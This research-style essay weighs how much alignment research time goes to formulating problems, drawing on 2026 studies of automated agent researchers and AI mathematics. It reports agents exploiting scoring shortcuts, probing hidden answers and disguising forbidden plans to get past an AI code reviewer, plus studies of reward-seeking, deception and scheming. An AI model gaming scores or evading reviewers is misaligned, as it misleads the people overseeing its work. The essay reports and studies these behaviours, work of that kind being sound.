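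People worked on the problem only on paper for about nine years before anyone tried to write even a toy program for it. In 2018, Nate Soares reported finding a solution to the original version while concentrating on something else. We can't convert the nine years into a share for formulation, because nobody recorded how many hours people spent on the problem, and each rejected solution led them to restate it. By comparison, logical induction was an unusually fortunate case, in which nearly everything else followed once researchers had the right criterion.

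### How a suspicion became a measurement

Formulation takes up a different share of experimental work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied a common worry about reinforcement learning, that when an automated grader scores a model's answers, the model may learn to do whatever the grader rewards instead of what its developers intend. As long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour, a model that learned to seek reward acts identically to one that learned what its developers intend, so nobody can tell them apart by watching them.

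The researchers, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, first had to decide what to measure. They chose a causal definition, under which a model is reward-seeking to the extent that changing its beliefs about what the grader prefers changes its behaviour. Reading the model's written reasoning could miss this, because a model may act on what it has learned about a grader without mentioning it. Stating the grader's preferences in the prompt was also unreliable, because some models recognised such prompts as tests and chose the answer they expected the testers to want. The researchers instead changed the model's beliefs by training it further on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, that described the grader as favouring some harmless coding style.

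That precise measure failed when the researchers tried it on models they had deliberately trained to please one known party (the grader, the users or OpenAI's leadership). Behaviour shifted by roughly the same amount whichever party the documents described. For example, after training on documents in which European law favoured a certain style, a model trained to please the leadership reasoned that the leadership must agree with the law.

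They fixed this by setting two parties against each other. One copy of the model learns that the grader wants a feature f and the developer wants the opposite, and a second copy learns the reverse. If R is the share of answers that contain f, the measure is

gap = R(grader wants f, developer does not) − R(developer wants f, grader does not)

In one experiment, f was breaking a promise to a supervisor in order to finish a coding task. The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that had included no safety training. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents had the grader rewarding task completion, and 9% when they had it rewarding honesty, a gap of 78 percentage points. For an early version the figures were 40% and 24%, a gap of only 16 points. (For coding styles, they compared odds instead of percentages, because a rate that is already close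 to 0 or 100% has little room to move.)

The new measure usually identified the party that each test model was trained to please. The exception was the model trained to please users, which leaned slightly towards the grader on three of the four sets of tasks. Højmark and colleagues think this model had not learned its preference well, and they have some evidence for that, but the measure is still less thoroughly tested for users than for the other two parties.

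Most of the computation came after the researchers chose the measure. For the coding styles alone, they trained 36 copies of each of four versions of o3 and ran them on 14 sets of tasks. Much of the thinking came earlier, but it also took a lot of engineering. They had to generate documents, train models with known preferences and run an experiment that failed before they knew what to measure. A timesheet would probably have listed most of this earlier work as coding and running experiments, even though they did it to find the right question.

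### How researchers spend their time

That makes surveys of working time hard to interpret. Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers for the research organisation Epoch AI in *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*. Six stressed that planning and forming hypotheses mattered, but their descriptions suggested that this was quick compared with writing and debugging code. Engineering remained core to the work even for senior people. Owen did not give percentages, because planning overlaps with designing experiments and reading other people's work. The full report, *Automation of AI R&D*, suggested measuring time directly as a next step.

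These interviews are now mainly of historical interest, since AI agents have taken over much of the coding that took up the researchers' time. Newer evidence is patchy. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (June 2026) listed more than sixty tasks in AI research and rated how far AI had automated each, but did not estimate how long they take.

*Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) reports the hours spent on a single project in which AI agents wrote multiple-choice questions. The researcher worked for about 80 hours over ten days and spent 8 hours (10%) framing the research and defining the problem. Building and running the software took 52.5% of the time, even though agents wrote all the questions. Designing the evaluation and analysing the results took another 15%, and in those last two days the list of criteria grew from 15 to 24. Deciding how to judge success is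 part of formulating the problem, so formulation took somewhere between 10% and 25% of the time. The share might be higher in alignment, where people often disagree about what a good answer looks like.

A larger record counts decisions instead of hours. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a report on a language model of that name, analysed 769 tasks carried out by 56 people developing the model. People made the final choice in 93.4% of decisions about goals or scope. AI proposed the option in only 16.9% of those decisions, compared with 55.4% of decisions about methods. Formulation also continued after the work began. When participants recalled the worst difficulty in each task, they said work resumed in 35.2% of cases because someone added context or clarified the requirements. But a decision about goals may take a minute or a month, so these percentages do not measure how much of the project was formulation.

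*Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) studied over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT. Reading and writing accounted for more than half of the average scientist's scientific messages. When scientists developed a specific research question, they usually supplied the idea and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. The messages show where scientists use AI, but they don't record the thinking scientists do without it.

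### Problem finding and creativity

Psychologists have studied whether people who are good at finding problems also produce better work. In the best-known experiment, from the 1960s, Jacob Getzels and Mihaly Csikszentmihalyi gave 31 art students a table with 27 objects on it. Each student chose some objects, arranged them on a second table and drew them. The researchers recorded how many objects the students handled, how closely they examined them and how unusual their choices were. Students who explored more before drawing tended to produce drawings that judges rated more original, and seven years later they also tended to be more successful as artists.

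Later studies found a weaker link on average. *Problem Finding and Creativity* (Abdulla, Paek and colleagues, 2020) pooled dozens of them and found a correlation of about 0.2 between problem finding and creativity, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Differences in problem finding therefore statistically account for about 4% of the differences in creativity.

The 4% describes differences between people, not the share of creative work that goes into finding problems. If every artist spent nine tenths of the day choosing a subject, and all did it equally well, the correlation would be zero. Many of the studies also used short exercises with students, which are very different from years of research on a problem that nobody knows how to state. The results suggest that skill at finding problems matters somewhat, but they count against the idea that it explains most of the difference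 between ordinary and excellent work.

### Other places where research gets stuck

In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed over 600 scientists, who reported that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week and that they put most of that time into more research. They also reported that their backlog of untested hypotheses had still grown. This suggests that good questions are not the scarcest part of science, since faster execution should otherwise leave scientists waiting for something to test. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones. The scientists also reported a substantial need to check AI output.

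This is good evidence that many scientists have more ideas than they can test. It tells us only a limited amount about alignment, partly because lab work slows down many of the sciences. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that AI has helped less with that work. Agents, by contrast, can run many alignment experiments themselves. An untested hypothesis also may not be a well-formulated question. Anyone can add "models might be deceptive" to a backlog, and it may stay there because nobody knows how to test it.

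The position paper *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) argues that structural barriers are the main bottleneck, and that useful automation of alignment research depends on building institutional capacity. It criticises the belief that the research is limited mainly by the ability of whoever does it, and so will speed up as AI improves. Some forecasters infer from this belief that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper argues for its claim rather than measuring it, but the claim is a useful reminder that research time is not all formulation or execution. A team with an excellent question and capable agents may still have to wait for computing power, access to a model or someone with the authority to act on the result.

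### Why the share matters

The earlier example of a ten-week project is one case of a general formula, which computer engineers call Amdahl's law. Suppose formulation takes a fraction f of a project's time and AI makes the rest s times faster. If the project used to take one unit of time, formulation still takes f and the rest now takes (1 − f)/s, so

total speed-up = 1 / (f + (1 − f)/s)

With f = 0.6 and s = 10, the new time is 0.6 + 0.04 = 0.64, so the project goes about 1.6 times faster. With f = 0.2, the new time is 0.2 + 0.08 = 0.28, so the project goes about 3.6 times faster. The table also includes the 10% from the question-writing project and the two counts for logical induction.

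| Share of time spent on formulation | Speed-up if the rest is 10 times faster | Speed-up if the rest is 100 times faster | Highest possible speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 20% | 3.6 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 42% | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.4 |
| 60% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| 84% | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The existing evidence is compatible with every row, so uncertainty about formulation's share alone could make estimates of how much agents will speed up alignment research wrong by a factor of four or more. As in the ten-week project, faster formulation can speed up research more than faster agents can. If formulation takes 60% of the time and agents make the rest 10 times faster, the overall speed-up is 1.6. Halving formulation time raises it to 2.9, whereas making the rest 100 times faster raises it only to 1.7.

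The formula leaves out several things, some of which would raise its estimate and others lower it. For example, it assumes that everything except formulation gets faster. Suppose formulation takes 20% of the time, and approvals, waiting for computers and human checking take another 20% and don't speed up. If the remaining 60% goes 10 times faster, the total speed-up is 2.2 times instead of 3.6.

It also assumes that faster execution does not speed up formulation. Højmark and colleagues learned from a failed experiment that they had the wrong measure, and agents could have run that experiment sooner. If formulation takes 60% of a project but half of that is experiments that agents can run 10 times faster, the whole project goes 2.7 times faster instead of 1.6.

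Another assumption is that people sit idle while agents work, when they could be formulating the next question. If formulation takes two weeks of a ten-week project, a researcher who does nothing else can start five projects in ten weeks instead of one. This holds even if the agents are no faster than people, as long as there are enough of them. In practice, the researcher would also have to read the results.

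The formula also doesn't cover projects that people would not have attempted alone. In the *Atria Dawn* records, participants rated 151 of 455 completed tasks, about a third, as infeasible without AI, so these tasks have no completion time without AI to compare with. The ratings are participants' own guesses, but if they are roughly right, a calculation based on hours saved misses a large part of what agents contribute.

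Finally, s averages over very different kinds of work. Agents may do one part of a project a hundred times faster than people and be unable to do another at all. The slow parts then take up most of the time, as formulation does in the table, so a modest f guarantees a large speed-up only if agents can do nearly everything after the task statement.

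## Whether a precisely stated problem is easy for AI agents

Two experiments from 2026 give some idea of how much agents can do once people have stated a problem. In each, researchers gave teams of agents an alignment problem with an automatic score and let them look for their own methods. Wen and colleagues published the first in April, on weak-to-strong supervision, in which a strong model learns from a weaker model's flawed labels. Chen and colleagues published the second in August, on ten common faults of language models.

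### Two researchers and nine agents

Before the agents started, two of the researchers spent seven days on weak-to-strong supervision themselves, tuning four methods from earlier papers. The simplest method trained the student on all of the teacher's labels, and another used only the labels the teacher was most confident about. Their best result was a PGR of 0.23, meaning the student recovered 23% of the gap between teacher and ceiling.

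Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, then worked in parallel for five days. Each had its own workspace, but they shared their findings and code. They could send predictions to the scoring server any number of times. After a combined 800 hours and about $18,000 in computing and model fees, they reached 0.97.

The two sides competed on unequal terms. If both researchers worked eight hours a day, they put in 112 hours between them, about a seventh of the agents' total. The researchers also tuned existing methods, while the agents could invent new ones. The result is therefore weak evidence of who does better research per hour, but it does show that $18,000 was enough to buy nearly all the improvement possible on this score.

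Some of the agents' methods were simple. One trained the student on the half of the examples the teacher was most confident about, then continued more gently on all of them, and reached 0.68. This method resembles one the researchers had already tuned, so patient tuning probably explains some of the agents' lead.

Another method, which reached 0.78, treated each label as unreliable evidence. Suppose the teacher says that answer A is better than answer B, and the teacher is right about 80% of similar examples. Before any training, the student gives A only a 30% chance of being better. Bayes' rule combines the two:

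(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.63

The student then trains on "63% A" instead of just "A". If the teacher were only guessing on such examples, the formula would return the student's own estimate of 30%. The agents' method estimated from the data how reliable the teacher was on different kinds of example, then repeated the calculation as the student improved.

Wen and colleagues write that agents succeeded in many directions the researchers had expected to fail. The researchers also spent far less time understanding and checking the agents' solutions than they would have needed to come up with them.

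### How much guidance the agents needed

Researchers gave each of the nine agents a different and deliberately vague direction, such as trying tools for examining a model's internal activity or thinking about giving some training examples more weight. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas and made much less progress, though Anthropic reports that they still reached almost three times the human score.

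More detailed guidance made things worse. In one version, agents had to follow a fixed sequence: propose ideas, write a plan, write code, run a quick test, run the full training and analyse the results. This stopped them from adapting the process to the idea. Without the sequence, they often ran a cheap experiment to check an assumption and ran the full training only if it held. In another version, Claude wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance. Most clustered around a few directions, and many that sounded well founded did not work, so agents wasted computing power on ideas they would otherwise have dropped early. These comparisons come from development runs, and Wen and colleagues did not repeat them at full scale.

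In a March 2026 forecast, Africa was confident about automation only where someone had specified the method as well as the goal. The results go somewhat beyond that, since these agents did better when people specified the goal and the score but left the method open. The agents found the method themselves, which is a large part of what people usually mean by research.

### Whether the methods worked elsewhere

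The researchers took two of the agents' best methods from the chat data and applied them to two new sets of questions. In one set, the model judges whether answers to mathematics problems are correct, and in the other, whether pieces of code are correct. The researchers could adjust settings such as the learning rate but could not change the methods. The best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, about double the human baseline. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but reduced performance on code. It relied heavily on the student's guesses before training, which were much weaker for code.

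The method based on Bayes' rule did less well on a production model. The researchers applied it to Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's own training system and data on which answers people find helpful. The best version improved the result by 0.5 points, which is within the noise. The researchers suspect they drew out the model's preferences too crudely, by asking for a single letter, A or B, without letting it reason first. One failed attempt with one method is weak evidence that such methods can't work at scale. But it does show that a good deal of work remained after the near-perfect score on small models, and that the task statement didn't include that work.

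### Shortcuts

The agents also raised their scores in ways that had nothing to do with weak-to-strong supervision. On the mathematics questions, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, and ignored the teacher. On the code questions, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked, or grouped them by the model that had probably written them and learned which groups contained more errors. Some tried many random starting points and kept whichever happened to score highest. Others worked out a few of the hidden answers by altering their predictions and checking how the score changed.

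None of the researchers had predicted these shortcuts, and when they patched the environment, agents found new shortcuts. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught using shortcuts. They also stopped using mathematics and code for the search and used them only to test methods that agents had developed on the chat data.

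The agents could make unlimited submissions, so the test questions guided their search, and 0.97 probably overstates the best method's performance somewhat. The 0.94 on mathematics is better evidence that the method works, because the agents had not developed it on those questions.

### Ten faults with public benchmarks

For each fault, Chen and colleagues chose a small openly available model, with between two and seven billion parameters, that showed the fault clearly. Five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to reduce the fault. They could at any time read a survey of published research that other agents had prepared beforehand. Each proposed method had to train the model in about half an hour on a single GPU, without copying behaviour from a stronger model.

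The score combined three to five public benchmarks for the fault. The researchers took the geometric mean of the shares of the gap that a method closed on each, which rewards even progress. If a method closes 80%, 80% and 10% of the gap on three benchmarks, the ordinary average is 57%, but the geometric mean is

(0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.4

or 40%. A method that fails to improve one of the benchmarks scores zero, however well it does on the others.

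As a human baseline, 28 researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. They had an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, and each had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They could spend up to eight hours on each idea. Chen and colleagues then implemented the ideas and scored them in the same way. The results for each fault are in an earlier version of the same paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. The human figures below include ideas that damaged the model's general abilities too much to qualify.

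| Fault | What the model does | Gap closed by agents' best method | Gap closed by best human idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | Exploits a proxy instead of doing what the user wants | 96% | 0% |
| Deception | Says things it knows are false when under pressure | 82% | 68% |
| Prompt injection | Obeys instructions hidden in the data it processes | 79% | 15% |
| Jailbreaks | Complies with a disguised harmful request | 67% | 10% |
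| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% | 0% |
| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information where it shouldn't | 57% | No ideas |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% | 23% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source does not support | 40% | No ideas |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it does not know | 39% | No ideas |
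| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% | 12% |

The agents passed the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. On deception, where the best human idea came closest, the average human idea closed 20% of the gap. Anthropic reports that the agents' best methods closed an average of 85% over several runs.

The human researchers were at a serious disadvantage because they submitted a written proposal and never saw a score. If a method failed on one benchmark, an agent could find out which one and try again, but a researcher scored zero. The agents' figure is also inflated because it is the best of roughly 150 noisy measurements. Chen and colleagues accept both points and treat the results not as a direct comparison but as evidence for a division of labour in which people choose or build the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents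 find.

For all ten faults, the agents' best methods also beat the untrained model on another benchmark the agents had never seen. The improvement carried over to models up to 4.7 times as large, and mostly to Petri, an auditing tool in which one AI model invents situations to provoke bad behaviour in another.

All ten winning methods lowered the model's instruction-following score, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points. Each drop on its own could be noise, but if rises and falls were equally likely and independent, all ten would fall only about once in a thousand times. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly reduced the model's knowledge, arithmetic or ability to follow instructions, but their test could only detect a drop in instruction-following of more than about 11 to 13 points. The earlier version of the paper describes the methods as "preserving" general capability, which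 the later version changes to "largely preserving".

### How original the agents were

The agents mostly refined published techniques. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach based on a 2023 paper. On deception, the best human idea and the agents' best method both involved asking the model a question plainly, recording its honest answer, and training it to give that answer when someone pressured it to lie.

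A model trained only in this way might learn to contradict whatever the user says. To prevent this, the agents' method included pairs of prompts that differed only in whether a statement was true or false. The model had to accept the true statement and correct the false one, so it could succeed only by paying attention to whether the statement was true. The human proposal addressed the same risk by including examples in which the model was pressured towards the truth.

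Chen and colleagues also tested whether human ideas made good starting points. They ran 30 teams of agents that each began from a human proposal and 30 that chose their own direction, and the two groups did about equally well. In a smaller test on jailbreaks, they gave each agent in a five-agent team a different human idea. These teams began with more variety but lost it within about 20 methods, and finished no higher.

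This seems to conflict with the April experiment, where different starting directions helped a lot. One possible reason is that the August agents started with a survey of the literature, so they already knew what had worked. The faults they studied also had well-known remedies, so varied starting directions may have helped less. Either way, the researchers' ideas for methods added little here, though their choice of benchmarks is a separate matter.

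### The same agents with a poorer question

To test how much that choice mattered, Chen and colleagues also ran a team on prompt injection with one benchmark instead of several. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark but only 2.0% on a second benchmark for the same fault. On a third, it closed −11.9%, meaning the trained model did worse than before.

Chen and colleagues repeated the test on jailbreaks with three teams of eight agents, each scored on a different benchmark. The teams proposed 1,188 methods in total, and each team made progress on its own benchmark. On the benchmarks a team had not seen, its winning method changed scores by close to zero on average. The agents were as capable and worked as hard as before, but the narrower task statement meant their work produced almost no general improvement. Chen and colleagues add that it is hard to predict which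 benchmark will lead to general improvement.

Even with several benchmarks, the last part of the search may have gained little. In the Petri audits for deception, where lower scores are safer, the untrained model scored 7.5. A method from the middle of the agents' ranking reduced this to 5.4, and the winning method reduced it to 5.7. The pattern was similar for prompt injection, but with a small further gain at the top of the ranking. The researchers tested only four methods for each of the two faults, so they could not tell whether the gains had stopped or slowed.

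Constraints mattered as much as benchmarks. In two larger runs, twelve agents worked for a week on ten faults at once, on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters. An easy way to make a model look safer is to make it refuse more requests, so the researchers rejected any method that increased refusals of harmless ones. The best acceptable method for the smaller model scored 21.6, while the best rejected one scored 48.0. Of the 73 methods rejected for that model, 69 failed this check. Without the check, the agents would have produced a higher-scoring but less helpful model.

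### A weaker model improves a stronger one

The plan to automate alignment research depends on AI systems helping to align their successors. In an early test, Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 work on an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. This version had received some initial alignment training but not most of what Anthropic normally does before release.

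Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tested more than 50 sets of data, and training on the best set closed 65% of the gap to a perfect score on Petri audits covering the ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. Sonnet 5's best set had only about 2,400 examples, built from simple templates and public data. Llama 2-Chat's training, by contrast, used over 1.4 million human comparisons.

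This is an impressive result for 60 hours of work, but the comparison favours Sonnet 5. It could aim directly at the audit that produced the score, whereas Anthropic's training has to cover far more than ten faults. Chen and colleagues say that the finding does not apply directly to overall alignment, and they did not test whether the improvement would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The two models also have similar scores on an index of general capability (156 and 158), so the test provides little evidence about a successor much more capable than its supervisor.

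### Cheating under tighter rules

The August experiment had much stronger protection against shortcuts. Agents submitted a trained model instead of a list of predictions and never saw the test questions, and an AI reviewer had to approve each method's code before they ran it. The researchers seem to have learned from April, when agents exploited several of the gaps these rules closed.

Afterwards, the researchers used Claude Opus 4.8 to search the transcripts for cheating and found attempts in 39 of 1,601, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In ten, it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight, it tried to get a forbidden plan past the reviewer by disguising it. Some attempts involved more than one of these. Only one of the 39 methods reached the top three for its fault, and none became a reported result.

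The true number may be higher, since the count includes only the attempts that one model noticed in transcripts of agents running on the same model. Anthropic is cautiously optimistic that the search found most attempts, because the agents still tend to reveal such plans in their written reasoning. Chen and colleagues add that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection, and that future agents might.

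### The work behind the scores

Neither team recorded how many hours people spent building its test, but both describe some of the work. Wen and colleagues put "substantial effort" into making their three sets of questions difficult and hard to cheat on. They checked that a model could not answer from memory, removed patterns that gave answers away, and collected code from various models so that writing style would not reveal which programs were wrong. Agents still got around some of these precautions, and only the chat questions were sound enough for the search.

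Chen and colleagues started from benchmarks that other researchers had published. For each candidate, they read about 25 questions and 25 of the model's answers. They checked that the official answers were correct, that the benchmark differed from the others they were using, and that the model was showing the fault rather than misunderstanding the question. They also needed each benchmark to run in about half an hour.

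Each of the ten faults needed three to five benchmarks, plus one held back for testing, for a total of 40 to 60. At 50 items per benchmark, that is 2,000 to 3,000 items to read, not counting rejected candidates. At two minutes per item, reading them would have taken 67 to 100 hours. This estimate is illustrative because nobody published the real figure, and it leaves out the work of designing the score, the rules and the software.

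It also leaves out the benchmarks. Separate research teams had spent years turning "deception" or "sycophancy" into sets of scored questions, and most of those benchmarks have their own papers. Formulation was a modest part of this project if we count only Chen and colleagues' time, but it may have been the larger part if we include the benchmark teams' time. Other people can, however, reuse the benchmarks with little extra work.

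### Old problems in mathematics

Mathematics offers a cleaner test, because some of its famous problems had precise statements decades before AI solved them. On 24 November 2026, OpenAI released AI solutions to what the optimization researcher Huiberts calls the field's two big open problems (*The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*). One concerns linear programming, which means finding the best value of a simple sum under simple limits, such as the most profitable mix of products a factory can make with its materials. Researchers already had efficient methods, but in the worst case the number of arithmetic steps grew with the number of digits in the data. The new algorithm is strongly polynomial, so the number of steps depends only on how many variables and limits there are. The other result disproves the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns how many edges one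 may have to follow between two corners of a many-dimensional shape.

Kalai (2026), in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, describes an unplanned experiment on precisely stated problems. Kalai ran two online projects, open to any mathematician, on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture in 2010 and the sunflower conjecture in 2015 and 2016. Neither project succeeded, but OpenAI's papers of 24 November settled both questions. Kalai had chosen the problems years earlier, so they were not selected because they were later solved, but two problems are a very small sample.

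It is harder to say how often AI fails. OpenAI reported spending less than $2,000 on each of ten problems it solved, all of which had seen no progress on their main result for at least a decade. In *1st August 2026*, Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had spent that much on without solving them. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, thezvi quotes an OpenAI researcher who confirmed that the company had tried other major problems without success.

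People also still contribute to some solutions. In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers from 1859. The proof is 17 million lines of code that a computer can check (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*). Alpöge steered Claude by starting with an easier version of the question and then moving to a version in which two ideas looked likely to combine (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*). Alpöge says Claude supplied an essential idea near the end of the proof. For the Hirsch result, OpenAI has not disclosed how much people steered the model or how much computing time it used (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint*).

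### Hard for people, cheap for agents

These problems were hard by ordinary standards. The Riemann hypothesis resisted mathematicians for over 160 years. Sometimes the answer was short but hard to find. In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which had been open for half a century. *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* (Howlett, 2026) quotes a leading mathematician who was surprised at how short the proof was. The history of chess and of adversarial examples is therefore still good evidence that execution can be most of the work for people, but it is no longer a good guide to how much effort the same kind of work will take when agents do it.

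AI agents can test methods at low cost. Chen and colleagues paid their human researchers $150 an hour, so an idea that took the full eight hours cost $1,200. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, so five agents working for the full 48 hours cost at most $960, plus the price of the GPUs, and tested around 150 methods.

The low cost depends on scoring each method quickly. Each method in August took about half an hour to train and up to another half hour to evaluate. If a test took a week, five agents working in parallel would need 30 weeks to try 150 methods. Chen and colleagues expect slow testing to become a real limit, because some faults may appear only when a model works on its own for days. Other faults are so new or rare that nobody has a benchmark for them, so agents would have no score to improve. In mathematics, agents can work without a score that rises gradually, but they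 still need a checker that can verify a complete proof.

A good score does not always mean that agents have solved the problem, either. On sycophancy, the best of 221 proposed methods closed about a quarter of the gap. Someone could fairly call the problem easy to work on, since progress was automatic and took few resources, but the agents were still a long way from solving it. These were also only benchmark scores. Bowkis and colleagues point out that researchers want to know whether a model will misbehave once people are using it, which they cannot measure in advance.

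## Whether solving the stated problem solves the intended one

A good benchmark score can be a poor guide to how a model behaves in use. Solving the stated problem can fail to solve the intended one even in mathematics, where the statement is exact and a computer can check every step of the answer.

### Erdős problem 124

Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved mathematical questions, which the mathematician Thomas Bloom collects on a website. In November 2025, Boris Alexeev gave problem 124 to Aristotle, an AI system made by Harmonic. Within hours, Aristotle found a proof and wrote it in Lean, a language in which computers can check proofs. The proof was correct, but it answered the easier of two questions that Erdős had asked.

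The problem is about making numbers by adding powers. Choose a few different whole numbers, each at least 3, and list the powers of each. For 3, 4 and 7, the lists are:

- 1, 3, 9, 27, …
- 1, 4, 16, 64, …
- 1, 7, 49, 343, …

The only condition is that the sum of 1/(d − 1) over all chosen numbers d is at least 1. For 3, 4 and 7, the sum is 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. Can we then make every sufficiently large whole number by adding entries from the lists, using each entry at most once?

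Google DeepMind's *Erdős Problem 124*, a page of formal statements in Lean, gives two versions of the problem. In the version Aristotle solved, every list begins with 1, as above. In the version Erdős and three colleagues published in 1996, the lists start at a higher power, which excludes 1, and the chosen numbers must have no common factor.

With the 1s, the answer follows from Brown's criterion. In order of size, the entries are 1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27 and so on. If the first entry is 1, and no entry is more than 1 larger than the sum of all the earlier ones, we can make every whole number. For example, the entries before 16 add up to 26. In general, the powers of d smaller than an entry x add up to at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Over all the chosen numbers, the total is at least x − 1, as the criterion requires. Without the 1s, the list begins 3, 4, 7, 9. No sum gives 5, 6 or 8, and someone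 has to prove that such gaps eventually stop.

In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), an online discussion among Lean users, Bloom wrote that the proof appeared to have no bearing on the harder version of the problem. Erdős had asked the easier version only in two fairly obscure collections in 1997, and Bloom speculated that Erdős might have meant the harder one and written it down wrongly. The 1996 paper is weak evidence against this, because it doesn't mention the easy argument, so its authors may have overlooked it. The mathematician Terence Tao said more firmly, in a comment that appears in Mindplex's *Harmonic's AI Aristotle claims solution to historic math puzzle*, that Erdős had left out a key hypothesis and that nobody had noticed until Alexeev tried Aristotle on the problem.

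Lean could not have caught this. It checks that a proof establishes the statement, and here the trouble was in the statement.

### Correct answers to the wrong question

In December 2025, a team led by Google DeepMind ran a mathematics agent on the 700 Erdős problems that Bloom's website then listed as open. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) reports that mathematicians gave a definite grade to 200 of the agent's answers, finding 137 fundamentally flawed and 63 technically correct. Only 13 of those 63 addressed the problem Erdős meant, including several where the agent had found an existing solution. The other 50 correctly answered a different reading of the problem's wording and were often trivial.

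Some of these misreadings came from copying mistakes on the website or slips in Erdős's own papers. More often, a technical term had two legitimate meanings and the agent picked the wrong one, because nobody had given it the definitions that Bloom's site uses. People could have prevented many of the failures with little effort, so the failure rate of 50 out of 63 is not fixed.

It also doesn't mean that most of the statements were bad, because a solver succeeds more often on easy problems and a misreading often makes a problem easy. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 70 of the 700 statements have an easy misreading and the agent solves 70% of those, but only 2% of the other 630. It gives 49 correct answers to the wrong question and about 13 to the right one, so about 80% of its correct answers rely on a fault even though only a tenth of the statements are faulty. The same effect should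 appear wherever agents search a long list of tasks for ones they can do. If the tasks are hard and the loopholes are easy, most of the first solutions will exploit loopholes, even if the list was written carefully.

Another large collection, described in *Formal Conjectures* (2026), contains 7,559 mathematical statements in Lean, 1,642 of them open research problems. Its contributors have corrected 291 statements that did not express what people intended. In at least 83% of these, the ordinary wording was accurate but the person or program writing the Lean version mistranslated it. In the rest, the ordinary wording was incomplete or mistaken.

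The original wording of Problem 978, for example, left out necessary conditions. It asked whether, for a polynomial f of degree k, there are infinitely many n for which f(n) is "(k−2)-power-free", meaning that no prime raised to the power k − 2 divides it. If k is 3, this asks for infinitely many values that no prime divides. Only 1 and −1 have that property, and a cubic polynomial takes those values only a few times, so the answer is trivially no. After several attempts to formalise the problem, the statement now requires k to be greater than 3 and not a power of two, and rules out polynomials whose values are all divisible by the same forbidden power. A mathematician would probably have understood the original as excluding such cases, but a machine that looks for any valid proof could use one of them to settle the problem.

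### From test results to a safety assessment

Mathematicians can usually recognise an answer that misses the point once they see it. Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving, of the UK AI Security Institute, argue that alignment researchers often won't be able to. They worry that honest agents and careful people could together produce a convincing safety assessment that is badly wrong. They leave aside the possibility that agents sabotage the research, or that nobody finds a solution.

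The argument starts from what the research has to deliver. Before a developer deploys a new model, someone has to estimate the probability that it is scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. The estimate has to be calibrated as well as low, so that among models with an estimated risk of 1%, about one in a hundred is scheming.

Some of the work behind such an estimate is crisp, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, and some is fuzzy, such as deciding what a research paper implies. A fuzzy task can still be easy to supervise. For example, people reliably recognise a bus in a photograph, though they would struggle to write down a rule for doing so. Bowkis and colleagues consider fuzzy tasks dangerous when human judgement on them is also systematically flawed. Their example is the widespread belief among nineteenth-century physicists that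 light travels through a substance called the aether. Physicists gave up this idea only after the experiments of Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905.

Crisp and fuzzy work are also hard to separate. An agent that searches for bad behaviour in another model has to make fuzzy judgments, even though its task seems crisp because it either finds some or doesn't. It has to choose which behaviours to look for, build a situation that might provoke them, and decide whether an odd transcript counts as bad behaviour. Those choices affect how much anyone can conclude if the agent finds nothing.

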